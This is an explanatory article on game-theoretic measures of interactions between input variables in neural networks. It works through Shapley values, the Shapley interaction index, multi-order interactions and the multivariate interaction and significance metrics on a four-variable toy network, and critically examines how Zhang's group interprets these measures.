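# Interactions between input variables as a measure of how neural networks process their inputs

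## Treating a network's inputs as players in a game

A neural network computes its output from many input variables, such as the patches of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. The effect of one variable on the output usually depends on which others are present, and this dependence is called an interaction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, give the example of the sentence "he is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together mean that he is a beginner, but neither word means this alone.

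Around 2020, Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University proposed two ways to measure interactions in trained networks. The multi-order interaction measures how a pair of variables interact in contexts of increasing size, and the multivariate interaction summarizes the joint effects within a larger set of variables as a single number. Zhang's group presents both as metrics for explaining "signal processing" in networks, a phrase that recurs in its papers, including *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Here the signal is the input, and the processing is whatever the trained network does to turn that input into an output, so the phrase has little to do with filters and frequencies.

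Both measures come from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how to divide the proceeds of joint work among the participants.

### From a network to a game

The analyst starts with a trained network, whose weights stay fixed, and one input. The analyst divides this input into n units, called input variables, which form the set N. For a sentence, these are normally the words. For an image, Zhang's group has divided the picture into a 16 × 16 grid and treated each cell as one variable.

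The next step is to find out what the network does when some of the variables are missing. Because the network needs a complete input, the analyst masks each missing variable by replacing it with a fixed value meant to carry no information, such as zero. For any set S of variables, the analyst masks all the variables outside S, runs the network and records one number, v(S), such as a classifier's score for the correct class. So v(N) is the output on the untouched input, and v(∅) is the output when every variable is masked.

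In the language of game theory, the variables are players, S is a group of players taking part, and v(S) is what the group earns. The game is just a table with 2ⁿ rows, one for each way of masking the input, and involves no strategy. Everything that follows depends on this table. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that score input variables, describes the definition of v as often the most consequential modelling choice in these methods, because it determines what it means for a variable to be absent.

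### The Shapley value

Suppose one wants a single score for each variable. Lloyd Shapley proposed the standard answer in 1953, and it has since become, as Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, puts it, a central solution concept of cooperative game theory. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time in random order, and credit each player with the change in v at the moment of arrival. The Shapley value φ(i) is player i's average credit over all possible orders:

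φ(i) = Σ p(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], where p(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. Each such set is a context for measuring the contribution of i. The factorials give each context size from 0 to n − 1 the same total weight, 1/n, divided equally among the contexts of that size.

The Shapley value has four properties:

- Linearity. If u(S) = v(S) + w(S) for every S, then the values for u are the values for v plus the values for w, and multiplying v by a constant multiplies all values by it.
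- Dummy. If i changes the output by the same amount in every context, so that v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = v({i}) − v(∅) for every S, then φ(i) is exactly that amount. The name is unfortunate, since a dummy player may matter a great deal. It just acts alone.
- Symmetry. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φ(i) = φ(j).
- Efficiency. The values of all variables add up to v(N) − v(∅), so they divide the whole output with nothing left over.

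No other scoring rule has all four, a result that *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Grabisch and Roubens, 1999) credits to the game theorist Robert Weber. Shapley himself used three axioms, with the dummy property folded into efficiency, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*. The uniqueness result is a large part of the method's appeal, but it only concerns how to divide v once somebody has chosen it, so it doesn't guarantee that the masking was sensible.

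### A network with four variables

A toy network small enough to work out by hand makes these quantities concrete. It has four input variables, and its output is

v = 3·x₁x₂ − 2·x₁x₂x₃ + x₄

where each x is 1 for a present variable and 0 for a masked one. In words: variables 1 and 2 together add 3 to the output, and neither does anything without the other. Variable 3 takes 2 away again, but only if both 1 and 2 are there. Variable 4 adds 1 whatever else is present. With everything masked the output is 0, and with everything present it is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.

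Take variable 1. In any context without variable 2 it contributes nothing. It contributes 3 in the contexts {2} and {2,4}, and 1 in the contexts {2,3} and {2,3,4}. For n = 4 the weight p(S) is 1/12 for contexts of one or two variables and 1/4 for the empty context and the context of three, so

φ(1) = 3/12 + (3 + 1)/12 + 1/4 = 5/6

A quicker method is to treat each term of v separately, which linearity allows. The Shapley value divides a product term equally among its variables, which follows from a formula in Grabisch and Roubens. Variables 1 and 2 each get half of 3 and a third of −2, for a total of 5/6, as before. Variable 3 gets a third of −2, and variable 4 gets the full 1.

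| Variable | Effect when it is the only one present | Effect when all others are present | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values add up to 2, as efficiency requires.

### What one score per variable leaves out

Variables 1 and 4 have similar Shapley values, 0.83 and 1, even though variable 4 contributes on its own and variable 1 contributes only in combination with variable 2. The Shapley values don't show this difference. A second network with the output 5/6·x₁ + 5/6·x₂ − 2/3·x₃ + x₄, in which no variable's effect depends on any other, has the same four Shapley values.

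This is a consequence of the method's design, not an error. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) point out in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* that a method with one score per variable has to divide the effect of an interaction among the variables involved. Their example is a decision tree that predicts a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and essentially 0 for everyone else. The average prediction is 20, so the Shapley value divides the remaining 60 points for that patient, assigning 30 to each symptom. When they showed this tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60 points, the equal split was also the most common answer. The equal split is fair, but it doesn't show that the tree combines the two symptoms with an AND.

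Variables with nearly equal Shapley-based scores often played different roles in the predictions studied by Oh (2026). *How do features act in an individual prediction?* examined random forests, which are collections of decision trees, on four tabular datasets: medical insurance charges, wine quality, California house prices and bicycle rentals. The study labelled how each variable acted in a prediction, for instance on its own, amplified by the others, or made redundant by them. Among pairs of entries whose scores had the same sign and differed by at most 10 per cent, 45 to 57 per cent had different labels, depending on the dataset. For example, alcohol content had scores of 0.170 and 0.175 for two wines, but it acted alone in one case and was amplified by the wine's other properties in the other. The exact percentages depend on the study's own thresholds and on the quarter or so of entries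 with a clear label, and random forests are not neural networks.

### The interaction of a pair

The simplest direct measure of a joint effect compares v({i,j}) with v({i}) and v({j}), with everything else masked, to see whether the two variables contribute more together than separately. Grabisch and Roubens start from this comparison but find it too narrow, because it ignores what happens when i and j join a larger group. In the toy network, the output is 0 when only variables 1 and 3 are present, the same as with either of them alone, so they seem not to interact. But when variable 2 is also present, variable 3 cancels most of what variable 1 contributes.

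So the comparison has to take place in a context S, a set of other variables that are present:

Δv(i,j,S) = v(S) + v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, group the four terms of Δv into two differences. The first, v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {j}), is the contribution of i when j is present. The second, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), is the contribution of i when j is absent. Δv is the first minus the second, so it measures how much the presence of j changes the contribution of i in context S. Swapping i and j gives the same number.

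The Shapley interaction index I(i,j) is the average of Δv over contexts, taken first over all contexts of one size and then over all sizes from 0 to n − 2:

I(i,j) = Σ q(S) · Δv(i,j,S), where q(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!

For variables 1 and 2 of the toy network there are four contexts. Δv is 3 in the empty context and in {4}, and it is 1 in {3} and in {3,4}. The empty context and the full one each have weight 1/3, and the two in between have 1/6 each, which gives

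I(1,2) = 3/3 + 1/6 + 3/6 + 1/3 = 2

For variables 1 and 3, Δv is 0 without variable 2 and −2 with it, so the average is −1. By symmetry, variables 2 and 3 also have an interaction of −1. Every pair that includes variable 4 has an interaction of 0 because variable 4 acts alone. In the second network, which is purely additive, every interaction is 0, so the index distinguishes the two networks, which the Shapley values could not do.

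Two other calculations give the same number and help interpret it. The first takes the Shapley value of i with j always present and subtracts the Shapley value of i with j always absent. Variable 1 has a Shapley value of 2 when variable 2 is always present and 0 when variable 2 is always absent, so the difference is 2. The second treats i and j as a single player, so that they enter and leave together, and subtracts from that player's Shapley value the values that i and j each have when the other is absent. Variables 1 and 3 have a Shapley value of 1/2 as a single player. With the other absent, variable 1 has a value of 3/2 and variable 3 has a value of 0, so the difference is 1/2 − 3/2 − 0 = −1.

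A positive index means that the two variables raise each other's contribution to the output, as "green" and "hand" would for a network that scores how inexperienced somebody is. A negative index means that one variable reduces the other's contribution, and redundancy is the textbook case. If either of two image patches is enough to raise a score from 0 to 1, then with no other variables present, Δv = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the second patch adds nothing once the first is there.

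But redundancy is not the only way to get a negative number. Oh constructs two cases with an identical index of −0.25. In one, the output is 1 if either of two conditions holds, and both hold, so each makes the other unnecessary. In the other, the output is 1 only if both conditions hold, and one fails, which switches the effect of the other off. The logic is opposite and the pair value is the same. (Here the replacement for a missing variable is a random draw from the data and not a fixed value, which is why the numbers are fractions.)

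Averaging over contexts can also cancel out an interaction. If we change the −2 in the toy network to −6, Δv for variables 1 and 2 is 3 whenever variable 3 is absent and −3 whenever it is present. I(1,2) is then 0, even though the two variables interact strongly in every context.

### Where the two measures came from

The pair index predates its use on neural networks by decades. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, trace it to the game theorist Guillermo Owen and report that Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later. Michel Grabisch then extended it from pairs to sets of any size. In 1999 he and Marc Roubens, apparently unaware of Owen's index, wrote that to their knowledge nobody in cooperative game theory had considered interaction. Their paper supplied the axioms for the extended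 index, which is the only one that agrees with the Shapley value on single players and satisfies linearity, dummy and symmetry conditions, along with a rule linking the interaction of a set to that of its subsets. Fujimoto and colleagues later found this last rule rather technical and tailor-made, and replaced it with more natural ones. The early applications were mostly in decision-making with several criteria, where the "players" are criteria such as price and quality.

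Pairwise scores for machine-learning models began to appear in large numbers in 2018. Lundberg and colleagues applied the Shapley interaction index to tree models, using a fast algorithm that exploits the structure of trees. For the fever-and-cough tree, the index is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20. Their method gives half of it to each symptom, so each symptom's 30 points consist of 20 of its own and 10 from the interaction. A follow-up, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), presents these scores as the first way to treat interactions in individual predictions that went beyond listing decision paths. Other researchers have since defined variants of the index. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) names several, including the Shapley–Taylor index, which includes the effects of larger groups in the pair scores.

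The Shanghai group's two 2020 measures extend the Grabisch–Roubens index in different ways. *Technical Note* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) splits I(i,j) by context size, with one component for each number of other variables present. This separates interactions that need only a few neighbouring pixels from those that need most of the picture, instead of averaging them together. The note gives the example of a pair of eyes, whose interaction should depend on there being a face around them.

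The other paper, *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2020), deals with groups of more than two variables. The general index of 1999 gives a separate value for every subset of the variables, so a twenty-word sentence has about a million values, each of which takes a lot of computation. The paper replaces them with one number for a chosen group by treating the whole group as a single player. Helpful and harmful effects inside the group can cancel in that number, just as they can in the average over contexts, so the paper also introduces a second quantity that keeps them separate.

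## Multi-order interactions: one pair of variables in contexts of different sizes

The Shapley interaction index I(i,j) averages Δv(i,j,S) in two steps, first over all contexts of one size and then over the sizes. The multi-order interaction is the result of the first step:

I^(m)(i,j) = average of Δv(i,j,S) over all contexts S of exactly m variables

The number m is the context order. It ranges from 0, when all variables outside the pair are masked, to n − 2, when all of them are present. Most papers call m the "order", but some use "order" for the number of variables in an interacting set.

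The second step gives every context order the same weight, so I(i,j) is the plain average of the multi-order interactions:

I(i,j) = [I^(0)(i,j) + I^(1)(i,j) + … + I^(n−2)(i,j)] / (n − 1)

In a 2020 technical note, Zhang and colleagues proposed this split to measure the scale of the patterns that a network uses. The split is algebraically exact, but this doesn't establish how well the context order captures scale.

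### The toy network at each context order

The toy network has the output v = 3·x₁x₂ − 2·x₁x₂x₃ + x₄. For variables 1 and 2, Δv is 3 in contexts without variable 3 and 1 in contexts with it. Its average is therefore 3 at context size 0 (the empty context), 2 at size 1 ({3} and {4}), and 1 at size 2 ({3,4}). The averages for the other pairs are calculated the same way.

| Pair | Context order 0 | Context order 1 | Context order 2 | Average, I(i,j) |
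|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Any pair with 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers for variables 1 and 2 fall because a larger context is more likely to contain variable 3, which cancels most of their joint effect.

Splitting the interaction by context size also reveals some of the effects that cancel in the overall average. In the example with −6 in place of −2, I(1,2) was 0, but the multi-order interactions are 3, 0 and −3, which shows that the effect is positive in small contexts and negative in large ones. Contexts of the same size can still cancel, and the middle value is 0 because it averages 3 from the context {4} and −3 from the context {3}. Ren and colleagues detect this cancellation by dividing the absolute value of the average Δv at each size by the average absolute value of Δv. The ratio is 1 if Δv has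 the same sign in all contexts of that size and 0 if the values cancel completely. In this example, the ratios for the three sizes are 1, 0 and 1.

### The same split for a single variable

Shapley values can be split by context size too. The multi-order Shapley value φ^(m)(i) is the average contribution of variable i, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), over all contexts S of exactly m variables. The size m ranges from 0 to n − 1, since the context excludes only variable i, and the ordinary Shapley value is the average of φ^(m)(i) over these n sizes.

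| Variable | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | Average, φ(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (and 2) | 0 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −2/3 | −2 | −2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both ends of this scale are familiar scores. φ^(0)(i) is the effect on the output of showing the network only variable i. φ^(n−1)(i) is the leave-one-out score, the change in the output when the analyst masks only variable i. Ren and colleagues show that a published method for detecting adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) uses the leave-one-out score.

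Kwon and Zou (2022), who are outside the Shanghai group, use the same averages by context size in *WeightedSHAP*, but they fill in missing variables from the data distribution instead of using a fixed value. They object to the equal weights that the Shapley value gives these averages. They argue that the equal weights come from the efficiency property and that some context sizes may carry more signal than others. In simulations with a linear model and 100 equally correlated variables, ranking the variables by Shapley value was not the best way to find those that recover the model's prediction soonest. Their method learns the weights from data.

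### From contributions to interactions

The two splits are connected. Going from contexts of m variables to contexts of m + 1 changes the contribution of i by its average interaction with the other variables:

φ^(m+1)(i) − φ^(m)(i) = average over all j ≠ i of I^(m)(i,j)

This holds because we can draw a random context of m + 1 variables by drawing a random context S of m variables and then adding one more variable j at random. The contribution of i is v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {j}) in the larger context and v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) in the smaller one. The difference between the two is Δv(i,j,S), and averaging it over S and j gives the right-hand side.

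This only works if drawing in two steps gives every larger context the same chance, which a short counting argument shows. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020), a paper about paying the owners of data, matches contexts of neighbouring sizes in the same way and gives an example with four players. Leaving out i, the other three players form three contexts of size one and three of size two. Each context of size one lies inside two of size two, and each context of size two contains two of size one, so every larger context is equally likely to be drawn.

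In the toy network, the contributions of variable 1 are 0, 1, 4/3 and 1, so the changes from each to the next are 1, 1/3 and −1/3. These changes equal the variable's average interactions with the other three variables, which are (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1, (2 − 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3 and (1 − 2 + 0)/3 = −1/3.

The technical note also shows that a variable's leave-one-out score minus its effect alone equals the sum of its Shapley interaction indices with all other variables. This follows from adding up all the steps. For variable 3, the leave-one-out score is −2 and the effect alone is 0, so the difference is −2, which is the sum of its indices −1, −1 and 0. A variable whose two scores are equal may still interact strongly with others, because positive and negative indices can cancel.

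### Dividing the output among pairs

The difference property leads to a formula for the whole output. Ren and colleagues prove it in three steps.

First, by efficiency, v(N) − v(∅) is the sum of all Shapley values, and each Shapley value is the average of φ^(0)(i) to φ^(n−1)(i). Second, repeated use of the difference property turns φ^(m)(i) into φ^(0)(i) plus the average interactions of i at all context orders below m. Third, one counts how often each interaction occurs. I^(m)(i,j) enters the contributions φ^(m+1)(i), φ^(m+2)(i) and so on up to φ^(n−1)(i), which makes n − 1 − m times. Averaging over the n context sizes divides it by n, and averaging over the other variables divides it by n − 1. The result is

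v(N) = v(∅) + Σᵢ [v({i}) − v(∅)] + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Σₘ w^(m) · I^(m)(i,j), where w^(m) = (n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1))

The sum runs over ordered pairs, so every pair occurs twice.

With four variables, the weights are 3/12, 2/12 and 1/12. The pair (1, 2) contributes 2 × (9 + 4 + 1)/12 = 7/3. The pairs (1, 3) and (2, 3) each contribute 2 × (0 − 2 − 2)/12 = −2/3. The single-variable effect is 1 for variable 4 and 0 for the others. The total is 7/3 − 2/3 − 2/3 + 1 = 2, which is v(N).

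The weight falls steadily as the context order rises. An interaction at the highest order counts 1/(n − 1) as much as one of the same size at order 0, or 1/255 as much for an image cut into 256 patches. This follows from the second step of the proof, because an interaction at order 0 changes the contribution of i in every larger context, while one at order n − 2 changes it only in the largest. The fall therefore comes from how the formula divides up the output and is the same for any network.

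Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, plot the average absolute size of I^(m) at each context order without this weight. A high curve at the right-hand end therefore shows that pairs still interact when almost all the other variables are present, but the formula assigns those interactions a much smaller share of the output than the curve suggests.

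### Other ways to weight the context orders

The falling weight can be interpreted through random orderings of the variables. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines a pair's index as the average of Δv over random orderings, where the context is the set of variables that come before both i and j. The earlier of i and j tends to fall near the start of the ordering, so small contexts are more likely than large ones. The probability that exactly m variables come before both is 2w^(m). A pair's combined share in the formula above therefore equals its Shapley–Taylor index when the index covers single variables and pairs.

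The Shapley interaction index instead fuses i and j into one player, who is equally likely to arrive at any point. A third index, the Banzhaf index, gives every context the same weight whatever its size. Since most contexts are of medium size, it depends mainly on the middle orders. All three are weighted averages of the same multi-order interactions:

| Index | Weights for context orders 0, 1 and 2 | Variables 1 and 2 | Variables 1 and 3 |
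|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2 | −1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 2 | −1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 7/3 | −2/3 |

Only the last row fits the formula for the output. Adding the Shapley interaction indices of all pairs to the single-variable effects gives 1, not 2. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, explain that the index was never meant to add up to the output. The Shapley values already divide up the whole output, so the pair values are extra information about which variables work well together. Gevaert and Saeys add that in machine learning it can make more sense to assign part of the output to a group, as the Shapley–Taylor index does.

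Even so, an exact division among pairs has to assign the effects of larger groups to those pairs. The term −2·x₁x₂x₃ involves three variables, and the formula gives a third of it, −2/3, to each of the three pairs. Shapley values have the same problem with pairs, whose effects they divide among single variables. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own index, where the largest sets covered absorb the effects of all larger sets.

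The multi-order interaction has four simpler properties at each context order. It is linear in v, it is 0 for any pair that includes a variable acting alone, it doesn't change when i and j swap places, and two interchangeable variables have the same interactions with any third. Deng and colleagues (2025) cite these four properties and the formula for v(N) as the measure's axiomatic foundation. That description is rather generous, because any average of Δv whose weights depend only on context size has the four properties, and the formula for v(N) holds for every possible table v, including one filled with random numbers. These results show that the arithmetic is consistent, but they can't show that a trained network works by combining pairs.

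The sign of an interaction also depends on the choice of v. Ren and colleagues consider setting v(S) to the entropy of the predicted class over many inputs, a measure of the network's uncertainty. I^(m)(i,j) is then the average amount of information about the class that i and j share, given the context. Redundant variables therefore have a positive interaction, rather than the negative one they have when v is a class score.

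### Separating the effects of smaller contexts

A context of m variables contains many smaller contexts, and I^(m) also includes their effects. When S = {a,b}, for example, Δv(i,j,S) combines the effects of the sets {i,j}, {i,j,a}, {i,j,b} and {i,j,a,b}. The technical note therefore defines a purified version that removes the effects of the smaller sets.

For a set T of other variables, let R(T) be the part of the interaction between i and j that needs all of T. It equals Δv(i,j,T) minus the sum of R(T′) over all smaller sets T′ inside T, starting from R(∅) = Δv(i,j,∅). R(T) is also the Harsanyi interaction of the set made up of i, j and the variables in T. In the dropout paper, Zhang and colleagues give the example of an eye that contains a pupil. The effect of the eye as a whole is what remains after subtracting the effect of the pupil alone.

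The purified component K^(p) is the average of R(T) over all sets T of exactly p variables. The note uses the letter J for it, but other papers by the group use J for other quantities. A context of m variables contains C(m,p) sets of size p, where C(m,p) is the number of ways to choose p things out of m, so

I^(m) = Σ C(m,p) · K^(p), summed over p from 0 to m

For variables 1 and 2 of the toy network, R(∅) is 3. R({3}) is 1 − 3 = −2 and R({4}) is 3 − 3 = 0, with an average of −1. R({3,4}) is 1 − 3 + 2 − 0 = 0. The purified components are thus 3, −1 and 0, and the formula gives

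- I^(0) = 3
- I^(1) = 3 − 1 = 2
- I^(2) = 3 − 2 + 0 = 1

as before. The technical note prints the binomial coefficient the other way round, as C(p,m). That can't be right, because C(p,m) is 0 whenever p is smaller than m, and the last two values would be −1 and 0. The dropout paper has the correct version, with a proof.

The components are successive differences of the multi-order interactions. K^(1) is I^(1) − I^(0), K^(2) is I^(2) − 2·I^(1) + I^(0), and so on. If I^(m) is the same at every context order, every component after K^(0) is zero. If it changes linearly with m, as in the toy network, only K^(0) and K^(1) can differ from zero. As m grows, small errors in the estimated interactions can swamp the result, because the absolute values of the coefficients at order m add up to 2^m, which is over a million for m = 20.

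Purifying doesn't undo the averaging, either. In the toy network, K^(1) for variables 1 and 2 is −1, but one set has an effect of −2 and the other 0.

### What the context order measures

In the technical note's example of two eyes in a face, the context is m other variables on the face. Zhang and colleagues write that the measure captures patterns of very few pixels when m is small, and patterns that usually involve the object's global structure when m is large.

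This illustrates Δv(i,j,S) well for one well-chosen context S. It illustrates I^(m) less well, because I^(m) averages over all contexts of m variables, and most of those are nothing like a face. Suppose a network divides a picture into 256 patches and adds a fixed amount to its score when both eyes and eight other patches of the face are all present. I^(8) is then practically zero, because only one in about 380 trillion contexts of eight patches contains the right eight. I^(m) is about 0.35 per cent of the full amount when half of the other 254 patches are present, and reaches 50 per cent when about 233 are present. A pattern of ten patches therefore shows up almost entirely at the highest context orders.

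The reverse inference fails too. If the output were just 3·x₁x₂, with 254 further variables that did nothing, I^(m)(1,2) would be 3 at every context order, including the highest, although only two variables take part in the interaction. Deng and colleagues blur the distinction between being present and taking part in the 2021 paper when they describe high-order interactions as complex ones in which more than nine tenths of the variables participate. In the toy network, variables 1 and 3 have their strongest interaction when all four variables are present, yet no term of the output involves more than three. A change in I^(m) as the context grows can reveal that many variables participate, and the purified components measure this change.

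The 2025 paper states more carefully that low and high orders describe the same pair in different surroundings, not different kinds of pairs. But it then interprets low orders as local meaning and high orders as global meaning. Its example is a pair of patches on a bird's head, which are recognizable with little context and become less ambiguous once the body and background appear. This may well be true of that picture, but it doesn't follow from the definition, which doesn't refer to what the patches show.

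The context order also doesn't measure distance, because the m context variables can be anywhere in the image. *MogaNet* (2022), a paper on the design of image-recognition networks, describes low-order interactions as collaboration "under a small range of context", which is easy to misread as a small area of the image. When Deng and colleagues measured interactions on images for the 2021 paper, they chose pairs of patches within two patches of each other at every context order, and drew the context at random from the rest of the image. At a context order of 5 per cent, the context was about 13 patches scattered over the whole image.

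## Multivariate interactions: one number for a whole group of variables

The multi-order interaction describes one pair of variables at a time, but a phrase may have six words and a face may fill a dozen image patches. A group of m variables (in this section, m is the size of the group, not a context order) contains 2^m − m − 1 subsets with two or more members, and each can have its own joint effect. There are four such subsets for three variables, 11 for four and 1,013 for ten. A full list of these effects can be unwieldy. In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024), a method that scores every subset produced 751 non-zero values for a single prediction of bicycle rentals from ten variables.

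*Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* (Zhang et al., 2020) replaces this list with one number for a chosen group A, the multivariate interaction B([A]). It adds a second number, T([A]), for groups whose internal effects cancel out.

### Which players are in the game

B([A]) extends I(i,j) to larger groups, using the calculation that treats a pair as a single player. A Shapley value depends on who else is in the game, so the definition has to fix the players each time:

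1. For the group, the players are A itself, merged into one player written [A], and every variable outside A. The members of A are either all present or all masked. The Shapley value of this player is φ([A]).
2. For a member i, the players are i and every variable outside A. The other members of A stay masked throughout. Call the resulting Shapley value φ(i alone).
3. The interaction is the difference, B([A]) = φ([A]) − Σ φ(i alone), where the sum runs over all members of A.

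Each of these games has n − m + 1 players and the same contexts, which are the sets of variables outside A.

In the toy network v = 3·x₁x₂ − 2·x₁x₂x₃ + x₄, the group A = {1,2,3} leaves out only variable 4. The merged player adds 3 − 2 = 1 to the output with or without variable 4, so φ([A]) = 1. Variables 1, 2 and 3 each add nothing when the other two are absent, so B([A]) = 1 − 0 = 1.

For a pair, B equals I(i,j), and like I(i,j) it is linear in v. If a variable that acts alone joins the group, B doesn't change. For example, B is 2 for both {1,2} and {1,2,4}.

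The masking in step 2 affects what the metric measures. In a later paper from the same group, *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) omit it and subtract the ordinary Shapley values, computed with all variables in the game. For A = {1,2,3} this gives 1 − (5/6 + 5/6 − 2/3) = 0. The result is 0 for any group whose members interact only with each other, because merging them doesn't change their total Shapley value. It can also be negative for variables that help each other. If the output is x₁x₂x₄, variables 1 and 2 have a Shapley value of 1/2 as one player and 1/3 each as two players, a difference of −1/6, while B is +1/2. Wang and colleagues interpret a positive difference as cooperation within the group, but the difference is closer to what the group gains or loses relative to the other variables when it merges.

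### The sum of all joint effects inside the group

B([A]) is the sum of the joint effects of all subsets of A with two or more members. For a pair, the joint effect is Δv. For three variables, the joint effect in S is the change in Δv(1,2,S) when variable 3 joins. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that it doesn't matter which of the three joins last. Larger sets follow the same pattern.

The Grabisch–Roubens index I(A′) of a set A′ is the average of its joint effect over contexts, with equal total weight for each context size. In the toy network, Δv for variables 1 and 2 drops from 3 to 1 when variable 3 is added, whether or not variable 4 is present. The index of {1,2,3} is therefore 1 − 3 = −2.

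The relationship with B is

B([A]) = Σ I(A′), summed over all A′ ⊆ A with at least two members, where the game for A′ leaves out the rest of A

The proof starts with any context S outside A. Adding the whole group to S changes the output by v(S ∪ A) − v(S). This change is the sum of the joint effects in S of all non-empty subsets of A, where the "joint effect" of a single variable is its contribution. For the toy network with S empty, the equation is 1 = (0 + 0 + 0) + (3 + 0 + 0) − 2. Averaging over all contexts S, again with equal total weight for each size, turns the left-hand side into φ([A]), the single variables' contributions into the values from step 2, and the larger subsets' joint effects into their indices. Subtracting the single-variable values from both sides leaves B([A]) on the left.

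Zhang and colleagues reach the same result through the recursive axiom of Grabisch and Roubens, which links the interaction of a set to that of its subsets. Grabisch and Labreuche (2007) explain in *Derivative of functions over lattices* that, for a pair, this axiom is the single-player calculation of I(i,j). Fujimoto and colleagues criticize the axiom, as does *Faith-Shap* (2022), but B doesn't depend on it, because the identity follows from the definitions alone.

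The condition about leaving out the rest of A is essential, as the toy network shows:

| Subset of A = {1,2,3} | Index with the rest of A absent | Index with all four variables in the game |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 3 | 2 |
| {1,3} | 0 | −1 |
| {2,3} | 0 | −1 |
| {1,2,3} | −2 | −2 |
| Sum | 1 | −2 |

Only the first sum equals B([A]). The second counts the term −2·x₁x₂x₃ in full through the triple and at half its value through each of the three pairs, so the term contributes −5 instead of −2. The main text of the 2020 paper gives the formula without the player sets, which makes this mistake easy to make, but the appendix includes them.

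In *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) write the player sets into every formula. They measure the interaction between two joining groups as B of the union minus B of each group. If {1,2} joins {3}, this is 1 − 2 − 0 = −1. Subsets with members from both groups contribute −2. The remaining +1 comes from within {1,2}, whose own interaction rises from 2 to 3 because variable 3 is no longer part of its surroundings. So the value of B for a group also depends on where the analyst draws the group's boundary.

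### Separating helpful and harmful effects

In the toy network, B([A]) = 1 combines an effect of +3 with one of −2. If the second were −3, B would be 0 and the group would look as though its members did not interact. Averaging over contexts has the same problem, but here the effects that cancel come from different subsets.

The obvious remedy is to add up the absolute values of the effects, which gives 3 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 5. This brings back the long list, though, because one has to calculate every effect before taking its absolute value. Zhang and colleagues instead divide A into coalitions, each of which acts as a single player. A division of A into coalitions that don't overlap is a partition. Its total value is the sum of the coalitions' Shapley values, where the game for each coalition C contains only C and the variables outside A. The group {1,2,3} has five partitions:

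| Partition | Total value |
|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 0 |
| {1,2}, {3} | 3 |
| {1,3}, {2} | 0 |
| {1}, {2,3} | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 |

B_max is the highest total minus the total for separate variables, and B_min is the lowest total minus the same quantity. The interaction significance is the gap between them:

T([A]) = B_max([A]) − B_min([A])

The total for separate variables cancels, so T is the highest total minus the lowest. In the example, B_max is 3 and B_min is 0, so T is 3.

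The identity for B shows that forming a coalition adds the joint effects of all the subsets inside it and leaves out the effects of subsets that span two coalitions. The partition {1,2}, {3} keeps the +3 and drops the −2, because variable 3 is in a different coalition. Zhang and colleagues give an example with four variables i, j, k and l, where only the pairs {i,j} and {k,l} have positive interactions and all other interactions are negative. Grouping all four variables together mixes positive and negative effects, but the partition {i,j}, {k,l} keeps only the positive ones.

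### Why T can miss part of the total

In the example, T is 3, while the absolute effects add up to 5. The difference of 2 comes from the harmful effect of {1,2,3}, which is −2. Any coalition that includes this effect contains all three variables, so it also includes the +3 effect of {1,2}. The lowest total for any partition is therefore 0 rather than −2.

The same thing can happen when only pairs of variables interact, because a variable can't belong to two coalitions at once. Suppose variable 2 has an effect of +1 with variable 1 and +1 with variable 3, while variables 1 and 3 have an effect of −1 together. The absolute effects add up to 3. The best partition totals 1 and the worst totals −1, so T is 2.

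T lies between |B| and the sum of the absolute effects. It can't be smaller than |B|, because the partitions include one that keeps all the variables separate and one that merges them all, and the totals for these two differ by B. It can't exceed the sum of the absolute effects, because each effect enters the difference between two partitions at most once. For the toy network, |B| is 1, T is 3 and the sum of the absolute effects is 5.

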